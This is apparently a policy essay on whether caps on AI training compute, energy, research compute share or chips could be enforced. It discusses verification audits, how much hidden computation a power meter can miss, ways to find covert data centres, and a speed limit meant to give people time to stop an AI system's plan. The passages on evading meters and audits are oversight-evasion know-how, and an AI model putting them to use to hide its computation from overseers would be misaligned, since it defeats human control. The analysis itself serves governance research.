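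But distillation requires a stronger model to copy, so it helps a laggard more than a leader. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* estimates that China is 4 to 8 months behind the United States but would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of its progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. How much distillation contributes is disputed. When American officials accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of distilling American models to build Kimi K3, Transformer noted that nobody knew how much of K3's ability came from distillation and how much from its developers' ingenuity.

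Under a worldwide cap, unlike a cap in one country, the strongest model to copy would be one trained before the cap. Smaller models could approach it, but distillation alone would not take them much past it. Scher's figures come from years when the leading companies kept training larger models that others could learn from, so the figures probably overstate how fast permitted models would improve after catching up with the old frontier.

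The cap could also count the larger model's computation, as Aguirre's would. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn that ambiguities in such accounting create loopholes, and propose seven principles for closing them. Even with good rules, an inspector would have to know which older model a developer had used. Barnett notes that the most capable open models take up only about one terabyte, and that a government that deleted a model could not prove to others that every copy was gone.

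### Longer reasoning

Longer reasoning before each answer can partly make up for a limit on training computation, though it uses more computation per answer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in pre-training computation.

Tadepalli reports a rough estimate from a 2023 study that developers who use 10 to 100 times as much computation in training can get the same performance with a tenth as much per answer. If the reverse also holds, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could match one trained with 10^26 by using 10 to 100 times as much computation per answer.

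That would be too expensive for a service with millions of customers, but a government with one hard problem could afford it. Barnett points out that a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train and only a few to run, so even a hundredfold increase in the computation used to run it would need only hundreds of chips, or a longer wait. A cap on training therefore limits what everyone can do cheaply more than it limits what one determined user can do.

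### Does the cap slow the algorithms too?

The times in the table assume that algorithms would keep improving at the same pace under a cap. But the experiments behind those improvements also need computation, and estimates of how far extra researchers could make up for a shortage of it range from almost completely to not at all.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 improvements to pre-training used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two well-documented models, and estimates the computation needed to develop each. By these estimates, half could still have been developed under either of two caps: the computation used to train GPT-2, or eight H100s. Barnett concludes that caps on computation alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

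This count gives every improvement equal weight, but Gundlach and colleagues found that a few matter far more than the rest. They trained small models, replacing one modern component at a time with its older equivalent, and measured how much more computation each model needed to reach the same accuracy. Together, the modern components reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of 10. Adding published estimates for other improvements brought the total gain to less than 100-fold, while the 2024 study had found a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

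Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the difference to improvements that help more as developers use more computation. The most important was the switch around 2017 from an older network design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, which today's language models use. In their small experiments, a Transformer needed between 8 and 29 times less computation than an LSTM, and the advantage grew with scale. Extrapolating to the scale of 2023, they estimate an advantage of 352 times. A better balance between model size and the amount of data contributed a further factor of 3.7. Together, the two improvements account for 88 per cent of the gains they could explain, on a logarithmic scale.

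If they are right, much of what looked like a steady stream of better algorithms came from developers using ever more computation on a few good ones. Another improvement, the mixture-of-experts design, uses only part of the network for each token. Its efficiency relative to an LSTM seems to grow by 63 per cent a year as developers train larger models, but it is twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer whatever the scale. Under a fixed cap, developers would get that doubling once.

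Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses figures from an earlier version of the same paper to estimate how much efficiency would have risen under a fixed training budget. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold for developers whose training runs kept growing. At a constant 10^18 FLOP it would have risen 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months instead of every 7. At that pace, efficiency under a cap would take about seven years to rise a hundredfold. Most of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to the Transformer. Forethought infers that a hard cap on training runs would work better than earlier estimates implied, and that the case for also restricting research on algorithms is weaker.

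There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on this. Gundlach and colleagues ran their experiments at no more than about 10^18 FLOP and extrapolated the results by more than four orders of magnitude. They left out improvements in data and all advances since 2023, including reasoning. Ho thinks most of the recent progress came from better data, and notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation. Forethought cites evidence that filtering out poor data helps small training runs most, which are the runs a cap would allow. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists other ways to work around a shortage of computation, such as extrapolating better from small experiments.

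Under a worldwide cap, a gain of about 3 times a year therefore looks more plausible than one of 60 times, but nobody has tested this under a real cap. If a treaty relied on the slower figure and that figure was wrong, the treaty would fail within two years.

### If computation stopped growing

Whitfill and colleagues carry the argument through to capability itself. In their model, time horizon Y depends on effective compute, A × C, where A is the efficiency of the algorithms and C the training computation. Efficiency improves through experiments, which use computation E, and each further gain is harder to find:

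Y = F(A × C), and the rate at which A grows is proportional to A^(1−β) × E^λ.

λ measures how much additional experiments help, and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. When computation grows steadily, A eventually grows λ/β times as fast as E, and an estimate for OpenAI puts λ/β at about 0.95. The time horizon then grows in proportion to computation, so halving the growth rate of computation also halves that of the time horizon. If computation stops growing, progress eventually stops.

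OpenAI projects that the growth of its computation will slow around 2028. In one forecast based on these projections, a model that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and one that completes them 80 per cent of the time would arrive seven years later than the trend suggests.

Recent data offer a rough check on the model. Up to 2025, OpenAI's time horizons and its research computation grew at nearly the same rate. Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use rose about fivefold between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, according to figures in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). If a dollar also buys about 1.4 times as much computation each year, the model implies that the time horizon should have doubled about every four months. METR reports a doubling time of 3.6 months. One company's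 accounts can't settle whether the model holds, but the growth it implies is not much slower than what METR measured.

Its weak point is the assumption that experiments are the only input to better algorithms, which rules out a software intelligence explosion. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add researchers as a second input. If computation were completely frozen and staff grew 1.6-fold a year, as OpenAI's has, the same formula implies that the time horizon would double about every five years. If AI systems multiplied the supply of researchers tenfold every year, it would double about once a year, which is still much slower than today but fast enough to defeat the purpose of a long treaty.

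Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that models with a fixed budget will end up nearly as good as the best, because additional computation brings smaller and smaller improvements. They start from a standard formula for the error, or loss, that a model makes in predicting text:

loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7.

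The loss can't fall below 1.7, and the excess above that floor shrinks slowly as computation grows. The excess is about 0.20 at 10^24 FLOP, 0.10 at 10^26, 0.07 at 10^27 and 0.03 at 10^29. A hundredfold increase in computation therefore lowers the loss only about a third as much starting from 10^27 FLOP as it does starting from 10^24. In one example, the lead of the biggest spender's model over a model with a constant budget peaks after about three years and then shrinks, since both benefit from better chips and algorithms.

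The two papers conflict less than they appear to, because *Meek Models* is about the gap between rich and poor developers, while Whitfill and colleagues are concerned with how fast the best models improve. Under a cap that everyone obeyed, only the rate of improvement would matter. Diminishing returns would make a slowdown in computation delay progress more, because each further step would take more computation than the last. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for diminishing returns, the delay to week-long tasks rose from two years to seven.

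The shrinking distance matters for cheating, because few governments would risk a hundredfold breach that brought almost no advantage. But models with similar loss can still differ greatly, as the jumps in OpenAI's record show. Gundlach and colleagues find that a lead lasts longer on tasks that require several correct steps in a row, and they are unsure whether their argument applies to models trained on their own output instead of human text. A government would therefore be unwise to assume that a rival gained little from a secret run of 10^29 FLOP.

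### How long a cap on training lasts

The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP and have been growing about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). At that pace, they would reach 10^27, the highest proposed cap, about a year and a half after passing 10^26. A cap of 10^24 would constrain them immediately, but its effect on capability would weaken over one to nine years, with shorter times more likely if better data and distillation keep producing gains as they have.

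The low cap is also harder to check, especially if inspectors have to trace distillation. Neither cap is self-enforcing, and a cap on training alone makes a breakout more tempting over time. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls the problem a software overhang. If a treaty delays training runs but not research, better algorithms pile up unused. If algorithms improved tenfold each year, a developer that broke the cap after two years would get a hundred times as much from its chips as when the cap began. The same jump would follow if the cap expired, and rivals might steal the unused algorithms in the meantime.

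### A limit on speed

Aguirre's cap on running systems, 10^20 FLOP/s, limits how fast a system computes rather than how much computation was used to train it. Keep the Future Human proposes that chips report their use to their owner and to an international agency, which would set limits with legal force in member countries.

Such a limit would constrain hardly any system today, since a single copy of a leading model runs on a few chips. Ten H100s perform 10^16 FLOP/s, so the cap would allow a system to run ten thousand times as fast, or ten thousand copies to work as one. The cap also does not limit how long a system may spend on a problem. A system running at the limit would perform 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP in a day, more than Scher's treaty permits for an entire training run.

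A speed limit can give people time. A plan that would take an AI system an hour without the limit might take it a week, during which somebody could notice and stop it. To do this, the limit would have to be far lower than 10^20, and it would become less restrictive as models needed fewer operations for the same answer. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* accepts an estimate that efficiency in running models improves about threefold a year, and attributes most of this to distillation. At that rate, a system at the limit could do 100 times as much useful work after 4.2 years.

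A speed limit on a cluster is comparatively simple to check. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists things inspectors can measure, including operations per second, memory and the connections between devices, and none of them depends on a model's history. Aguirre's limit is harder to check because it covers the computation behind each output. An inspector would have to establish which chips contributed to an answer, and whether a thousand copies of a model that exchange information count as one system.

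A speed limit on training clusters gives useful warning only of very large runs. At Miotti and colleagues' limit of 10^19 FLOP/s, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes only 28 hours. A country with plenty of chips could also exceed the limit soon after deciding to, without building anything. The attraction of a speed limit is that engineers could build it into the hardware.

### A limit on the share spent on research

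The AI Futures Project would limit how companies use their computation rather than the total amount. It suggests that the American government require them to use at least 70 per cent of their computation to serve customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research whose code and results they publish. That would leave at most 5 per cent for making models more capable. The publication requirement is meant to discourage companies from passing off capability research as safety work, since their competitors would get the results for free.

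Tom's Hardware reports that in the first half of 2026, at least 66 per cent of Anthropic's spending on computation went to training, research and internal use, and at most 27 per cent to serving customers. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) take a hypothetical company with a similar split and propose cutting capability research from about two-thirds of its computation to 20 per cent or less. On the AI Futures Project's blog, they estimate that a 15 per cent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They think this delay would most likely be insufficient, and want governments to use it to set up something more durable.

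The delay is so short because total computation grows quickly. Cutting capability research from 66 to 15 per cent of the total divides it by 4.4, but Anthropic's total spending on computation grew 3.8-fold in a year. At that rate, its capability research would return to its old size in about 13 months. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, long-run progress depends on how fast research computation grows, whatever its share of the total. Holding the share at a lower level therefore delays progress once, after which it continues at its old speed unless the total also stops growing. The AI Futures Project adds that most of the time gained comes early, while models are still fairly weak, although the time would be worth more later.

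A cap on the share closes a gap left by a limit on total computation. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* notes that a company whose stock of chips grows slowly can still enlarge its biggest runs fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger part of the stock. The cap also slows the research that builds up Lifland's software overhang.

The limit then depends on how companies account for their computation. Dean and Larsen describe how a company would do this. It would log every job on its chips, recording the hours used, the type of chip, the person responsible, and the model and data involved. It would convert the hours into a common unit such as H100-equivalents and separate the jobs that improve capability from those that don't, counting any job that does both as capability research. Every two weeks or so it would publish the totals,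 with an estimate of the error and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from outside capability research. An independent auditor would check the result.

Dean and Larsen concede that this basic version would not withstand a company determined to mislead the auditor, but they argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent even in that case. Nobody has tried the scheme, so the figure is a forecast. If the 6 per cent is a share of the company's total computation, a company that reports 15 per cent could be using 21. A company that reports 5 per cent, the AI Futures Project's limit, could be using 11, more than double the limit. For a company with a million H100-equivalents, 6 per cent is 60,000 of them, which at one-third use could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in 14 hours. An audit this accurate could show whether a company had shifted most of its computation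 to customers, but it could not verify compliance with a low cap on training.

The audit also depends on separating capability research from other work, which is hard. Dean and Larsen admit that they cannot define capability research crisply, and the AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture. Work for customers can also feed back into capability, for instance when a company trains on the output of its customers' sessions. Audits between governments are harder still, because the tools for checking another country's data centres are unfinished. David (in Somerville) (2026) writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that until those tools are ready, a treaty would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites.

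A share cap costs companies less than a shutdown, because chips that serve customers earn money. Anthropic took in $2.08 for every dollar it spent on computation in the second quarter of 2026, and says customers want more than it can supply. It still put two-thirds of its computation into research, which suggests that it expects a lot from the next model and that the temptation to exceed a cap would be strong.

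Some proposals are less restrictive. The Institute for Progress (IFP), in Washington, would shift resources away from automated AI research only once it crossed a threshold of serious risk. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that diverts computation from its customers to extra safety research and leaves capability research alone. If development at full speed carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, this lowers the chance to 51 per cent. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered it by at most one more percentage point, to about 50 per cent. A cap on research would add little in that model, though the model also limits how long a regulator may delay new capabilities.

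Companies in one country might keep to a share cap if their government enforced it, and published accounts would show each company that the others were complying. But the AI Futures Project expects an American cap to hold only while the United States stays ahead. If China were about to take the lead, American companies would be allowed to speed up again.

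## Would a limit on energy be harder to get around?

A cap on computation restricts capability less as algorithms improve, and inspectors need a developer's records to check it. A limit on electricity looks harder to get around because every computation uses some. A developer can copy a model or an algorithm for almost nothing but must generate or buy every kilowatt-hour. Utilities already meter their customers for billing.

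AI data centres draw enough power to be noticed. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts their worldwide power capacity at about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, comparable to New York State's peak demand. The capacity of the largest single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

### Energy is one factor of three

The effective compute that a developer gets from its electricity is

effective compute = energy × operations per joule × algorithmic efficiency.

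A run of 10^24 FLOP, the lowest proposed cap, uses about 280 megawatt-hours (10^12 joules) on H100s at full speed. An energy cap at that level would therefore initially match the compute cap.

After that, an energy cap would loosen faster than a FLOP cap. A FLOP cap fixes the product of the first two factors, so only better algorithms can loosen it. An energy cap fixes only the first, so better chips loosen it too. According to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), the energy efficiency of the leading chips doubles about every two years. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) finds much the same trend. A trillion operations at 16-bit precision took 14.14 joules on Nvidia's P100 chip in 2016, 1.28 on the A100 in 2020 and 0.44 on the B200 in 2024.

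If developers replace their chips as better ones arrive, and chips improve by 40 per cent a year, the two caps loosen a hundredfold after these times:

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Cap on FLOP | Cap on energy |
|---|---|---|
| None | never | 13.7 years |
| 1.7 times | 8.7 years | 5.3 years |
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 3.2 years |
| 10 times | 2.0 years | 1.7 years |

An energy cap is always looser than a compute cap, though the difference is small if algorithms improve quickly. Freezing the stock of chips as well would remove the difference, but the treaty would then depend on controlling chips.

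A cap on energy might also make chips improve faster. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026), on the company's own AI chips, reports that designers now care more about performance per watt than about performance relative to the total cost of owning the machine, because power for new data centres has become hard to secure. A legal limit would give them another reason to prioritise performance per watt.

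Operators could also do more with the energy they are already allowed. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the energy use of 46 models in 1,858 configurations on H100 and B200 chips. Handling more requests at once, which keeps a chip busier, cut the energy per token by a factor of 3 to 5. Operators can make such gains only once, but the gains could offset a good part of a cut in the energy allowance.

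*Intelligence per Watt* (2025) reports that the number of correct answers per joule on small machines such as laptops rose 18-fold in 16 months. Better models contributed a factor of 3.0 and better chips a factor of 5.9. This is good evidence that AI can do more and more with a fixed amount of energy. It is weaker evidence about the most capable systems, because the ratio also rises when a newer machine gives the same answers using less energy.

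There is still a case for limiting electrical power. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. If total electrical power stopped growing, computing capacity could grow only as fast as chips became more efficient, about 1.4-fold a year. Each doubling of the time horizon would then take about 2.7 times as long in Whitfill and colleagues' model, which assumes that progress follows the growth of computation. The model leaves out AI systems doing the research themselves, so the true delay could be much smaller.

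### How far off the physical limit is

Better chips cannot loosen an energy cap for ever. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, k × T × ln 2. Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature that is

1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10^-21 joules,

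so one joule can pay for erasing at most about 3 × 10^20 bits.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, use this to calculate a ceiling on the efficiency of AI chips. An operation that takes in two 8-bit numbers and puts out one must erase at least 8 bits, and they assume 10. That gives a ceiling of 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. They put today's chips at about 10^13, well above the B200's 2.3 × 10^12 at 16-bit precision. On their figures, chips could still become about three million times as efficient, which would take 44 years if efficiency grew 40 per cent a year.

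Current chip designs would reach their efficiency limit much earlier. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that they can improve only about 200-fold, which would take 16 years at the same pace. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) describes a US Energy Department roadmap that aims to improve the energy efficiency of microelectronics 100-fold in ten years, compared with about 29-fold on the present trend, and 1,000-fold in twenty years.

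Landauer's limit also applies only to operations that erase information. Reversible computing avoids erasing it and could in principle use less energy than the limit, though nobody has built a useful AI chip that way.

Davidson and colleagues estimate how much further effective compute could grow from each of three sources, leaving aside regulation and other human constraints.

| Source of growth | Remaining room | Would a cap on energy limit it? |
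|---|---|---|
| Better software | about 10^13 | no |
| Better chip technology | about 10^2 with current designs, 10^6 near Landauer's limit | no |
| More chips | about 10^5 on Earth, another 10^9 with solar power from space | yes |

A cap on energy would therefore prevent growth that needs more power stations but leave room for growth by a factor of about 10^19. The software figure is the least certain part of this estimate. Davidson and colleagues start from a hypothetical future model trained with 10^29 FLOP, which is 10^5 times the 10^24 FLOP they estimate a person's brain performs in a lifetime of learning. They then multiply by 10^4 to 10^12 for better data and for algorithms better than the brain's, and take the midpoint. If a model as able as a person were trained with only 10^26 FLOP, there would be a thousand times less room. Davidson and colleagues call their estimates a rough research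 note, but even if the total were too high by a factor of a million or a billion, the remaining room would be far too large for an effective cap.

### Twenty watts

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so a 10-megawatt data centre draws as much power as 500,000 brains. Over 30 years of growing up and learning, a brain uses about 5 megawatt-hours, which the data centre uses in half an hour.

The amount of computing the brain does with its 20 watts is much less certain. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) uses an estimate of 10^18 operations a second, which would make the brain nearly 20,000 times as efficient as a B200. Davidson and colleagues' lifetime figure implies about 10^15 a second, which would make it only about 20 times as efficient. The argument about energy doesn't depend on which estimate is right, because we know both how much power the brain uses and what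 it can do.

Human-level ability is therefore physically possible on very little energy. To rule it out on physical grounds, a limit would have to be below 20 watts per system, which would ban most personal computers. This doesn't mean that engineers know how to match the brain. Evolution spent hundreds of millions of years shaping it, and the 5 megawatt-hours don't include the energy used in that process. An energy cap can bind today because AI hardware and software are less efficient than the brain, but it will limit AI less as they become more efficient.

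### What a power cap provably rules out

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, prove that under certain conditions a cap on power makes runaway growth impossible. By runaway growth they mean that capability becomes infinite in a finite time. Their starting point is an inequality for the speed at which capability I can grow:

dI/dt ≤ Φ(I) × φ.

Φ(I) describes how strongly a system's present capability speeds up its further improvement. The other term, φ, is the most improvement the power supply can support. To calculate φ, Jafari and colleagues divide power by Landauer's minimum energy for erasing a bit, which gives the most bits the system can erase each second, and multiply the result by the most capability it can gain per bit. A cap on power keeps φ finite.

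Whether growth can then run away depends on Φ. Suppose capability starts at 1 and φ is 1 per year. If Φ(I) = I, so that a system twice as capable improves twice as fast, capability grows exponentially. It reaches 2.7 after one year and 22,000 after ten, but never becomes infinite. If Φ(I) = I², so that a system twice as capable improves four times as fast, capability is 1/(1 − t) after t years. It reaches 2 after six months and becomes infinite after one year, with no change in the power supply.

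The proof therefore covers the case in which feedback is linear or weaker and the capability gained per bit has an upper limit, but whether those conditions hold is disputed. A software intelligence explosion involves strong feedback through better algorithms, and the same paper shows that such feedback, if strong enough, produces a runaway even when all resources are held fixed.

Even where the conditions hold, the guarantee is modest. A system whose capability doubled every month would satisfy the theorem and be 4,096 times as capable after a year. Since φ comes from Landauer's limit, it also allows far more computation than any present chip could do with the same power. The proof rules out only infinite capability, which no real machine would reach anyway, so it doesn't show that capability would stay below a finite level that people consider dangerous, as a cap requires.

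### What a power meter shows

If a treaty capped energy use, a sealed meter at a known site would measure compliance directly. Most proposals instead cap computation and would use the meter to estimate it, as in Baker and colleagues' scheme.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate how much computation an operator could hide from such a meter. They assume that the meter is perfect and tamper-proof, that inspectors have confirmed by other means that the declared work ran, and that the operator controls everything else.

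The difficulty is that the energy used per operation varies. On an Nvidia A100, Kimpson and colleagues measured between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, a 25-fold range. Most of the range came from the precision of the numbers, and their values accounted for nearly another factor of two. The chip's idle power also varied, from 63 to 96 watts, depending on what it had just been doing. Suppose the declared work could have used anything from 50 to 100 kilowatt-hours and the meter reads 100. The inspector cannot rule out that the declared work used 50 and undeclared work used the rest.

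They report the largest amount of hidden work that the meter cannot rule out, as a share of what the machine could do if it spent the whole period on the declared kind of work. With a meter and a check on the precision of the declared work, the worst case is 1.16. It can exceed 1 because the chip performs low-precision operations faster. This upper bound assumes the operator has every advantage at once, which may not be possible in practice. So they also built pairs of runs with equal total energy, one honest and one with extra work, and hid at most 0.41 this way.

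Further checks lower the upper bound. The table gives the figure for each check and the time that share of 10,000 H100s would need to finish a hidden run.

| What the inspector has | Hidden work | 10^24 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meter and checked precision | at most 1.16 | 1 day | 2.7 years |
| The same, as demonstrated | at least 0.41 | 2.8 days | 7.7 years |
| Also repeats the declared work on trusted chips | at most 0.34 | 3.4 days | 9.3 years |
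| Also assumes the hidden work resembles two tested language-model workloads | at most 0.071 | 16 days | 45 years |
| Also knows the chip was never idle and cold | at most 0.059 | 20 days | 54 years |

The times are illustrative, since Kimpson and colleagues tested one chip model and give no bound for a whole facility. The lower rows also depend on information that inspectors can't yet get. Repeating the declared work helps only if they know how fast the operator's chips were running, and no method for establishing that is ready to use. Without it, the bound stays at about 1. The step from 0.34 to 0.071 rests on an assumption about what a cheater would want to compute, which inspectors can't confirm with the meter.

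Kimpson and colleagues conclude that power readings limit hidden computation "only weakly" on their own. That may be enough for the highest proposed caps. Even in the worst case, a hidden run of 10^27 FLOP on this site would take almost three years, which leaves time for other evidence to surface. But the same meter would be of little use against a hidden run of 10^24 FLOP, which would take a day.

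### Finding sites through their electricity

A meter helps only at sites that inspectors know about. To find other sites, inspectors could search utility records for customers with the high, nearly constant load typical of a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how well this would work for data centres of different sizes.

A load of 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, stands out, but so do many others. One estimate puts the number of data centres above that size at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, which is probably too low because it misses many company-owned and Chinese sites. Aluminium smelters, chip factories, paper mills and large hospitals also run around the clock. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, with a combined capacity of about 10,275 megawatts. Utility records could give inspectors a list of places to visit, but wouldn't show which ones are AI data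 centres.

Smaller sites are much harder to find. By the same estimate, there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough for 100 H100s. The United States has millions of commercial customers of that size, including supermarkets and cold stores. Scher and colleagues' treaty would monitor clusters of 16 H100s, which draw about 16 kilowatts, roughly as much as a dozen American homes.

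Utilities would have to cooperate too, and they would probably answer to any government that wanted to hide a site. An operator can also generate its own electricity, which leaves no utility record. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that policies encouraging data centres to bring their own power could make this normal. They recommend combining utility records with satellite images, since a building that looks ordinary from above may still use a suspicious amount of power.

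Detection also depends on how often a utility reads its meters. Hourly readings would show a new 10-megawatt load the same day, while monthly readings could miss a whole training run of 10^24 FLOP.

### Who would enforce it?

No government can break Landauer's limit on the energy efficiency of computing, so it needs no enforcer, but it is far too high to be a useful cap. A 10-megawatt site operating at the limit would perform 3 × 10^26 operations a second and complete a run of 10^27 FLOP, the highest proposed cap, in about three seconds.

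Power shortages also limit AI without a treaty, for a while. A data centre can't draw more than its grid connection allows, and new power stations take years to build. But companies work hard to remove this limit, because it costs them money. *Trends in AI* estimates that they can build a gigawatt-scale site in about two years. Epoch AI has also argued that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think, and has sketched a 10-gigawatt training run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. If training can be spread out this way, a shortage in one region would only move the work elsewhere.

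Data-centre moratoria, which stop new construction by law, are the closest political measure so far to a cap on AI's energy use. They spread quickly in the United States in 2026. Bernard (2026), in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, counted almost 400 new bills on data centres in twelve months. About 11 per cent of the bills for the 2026 sessions created or increased incentives for building data centres, down from 32 per cent in the previous count.

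Most early attempts to pause data center construction failed or stayed local. By March, lawmakers in at least 11 states had proposed temporary bans, but no state had enacted one, according to KBIA's *Temporarily banning data centers draws interest from some state, local officials* (2026). St. Charles, Missouri, had stopped construction for a year, while Hood County, Texas, dropped a similar plan after a state senator threatened legal action. In April, Maine's legislature sent its governor a bill to pause projects of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027 (Broadband Breakfast's *Maine Set to Become First State to Halt New AI Data Centers* (2026) describes its terms).

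New York went further. In June its legislature passed a one-year halt on permits for data centres expected to draw more than 20 megawatts. In July Governor Kathy Hochul instead signed a narrower executive order, which created the first statewide moratorium, according to Mondaq's *Using Temporary Pauses To Develop Permanent Regulation*. Developers have challenged other moratoria in court, and several local governments have withdrawn or replaced theirs.

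Senator Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed to stop all new data centres until lawmakers had passed protections against the dangers of AI. Senator John Fetterman, a Democrat, replied that "A moratorium is China First" (Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders, AOC Introduce Bill to Pause Data Center Growth* (2026)). By the summer the idea still had few supporters in Congress (Siegel and Portuondo's *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (2026)). The House voted for a milder measure that would make state regulators consider whether data centres should pay for the electricity they use (News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026)). But after the November midterm elections, in which data centres were a major issue, leading and incoming House Democrats called for a national moratorium (Times Republican's *Some US House Dems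 urge a national moratorium* (2026)).

Most of this opposition concerns electricity bills, water, noise and land. Few of the measures aim to limit what AI can do, and their design reflects that. A threshold of 20 megawatts makes sense for protecting a local grid, but a site just below it can hold nearly 20,000 H100s, which at one-third use would complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in under two days. Local motives do help with enforcement, because voters who live beside a proposed site have their own reasons to report it and insist on the rules, whatever they think about superintelligence.

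A moratorium in one state also sends developers to other states. Tracey Hyatt Bosman, who advises companies on where to build, called local restrictions "a red flag" that limits where they look. Fetterman's objection applies the same reasoning to countries. If only the United States stopped building, it would lose the benefits of building while other countries kept them, as in the treaties Barrett describes that many countries don't join.

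A moratorium that both the United States and China observed would be more stable. With electrical power frozen, each country's computing power would double only about every two years, instead of every six months as in Gan's example, so the response window would shrink more slowly. Each country would still have to watch for new power plants and hidden sites in the other's territory, and both could keep upgrading the chips in their existing data centres.

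## Can a limit on chips be counted, located or built in?

A freeze on electrical power would leave both countries free to fill their data centres with better chips. A cap on the chips themselves closes that gap if the parties count capacity in H100-equivalents, because a better chip then uses up more of the allowance. Better algorithms would still loosen the cap as fast as they would loosen a cap on FLOP. But chips are easier to track than computation, because every chip has to be manufactured, shipped, installed and cooled.

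### Few companies can make them

Koopmanschap and Barten describe a supply chain that depends on a few companies. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced logic chips, which do the arithmetic, and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory, a stacked kind called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). More of one part can't make up for a lack of another, so a government that controls any one step can limit the output of the whole chain.

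China is building its own chip supply chain. The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reports that Huawei will release its Ascend 960DT in early 2027, several months ahead of schedule, and expects each generation to have roughly double the computing power of the last. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 current-generation Ascend chips in Inner Mongolia, ten times as many as its head had told investors he could get. City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 clusters of the older Ascend 910C are in use. Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) lists the 384-chip version of that cluster as about as fast as 230 H100s, so 1,000 clusters of that size would match about 230,000 H100s.

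Memory remains China's weak point. No Chinese company can yet make HBM in volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026), and CXMT, the country's largest maker of working memory, has no EUV machines. Huawei ships HBM of its own design but doesn't say who makes it. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI reports that the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. It expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips, when they can get them, for at least the next few years.

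A treaty that relied on this concentration would therefore work better now than later. Ansari (2026) surveys 20 ways to govern AI through its hardware in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, and describes this opportunity as a narrowing window. Ansari also cites a game-theoretic study which found that very strict export controls can backfire by pushing the rival to develop its own chips sooner.

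### Chips that went missing

The nearest thing to a real test of tracking chips is the American effort since 2022 to keep the best ones out of China, and the results are poor. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing capacity. Indictments and investigative reports account for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and the rest is inferred from smuggling that went undetected.

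Trade records also suggest this. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

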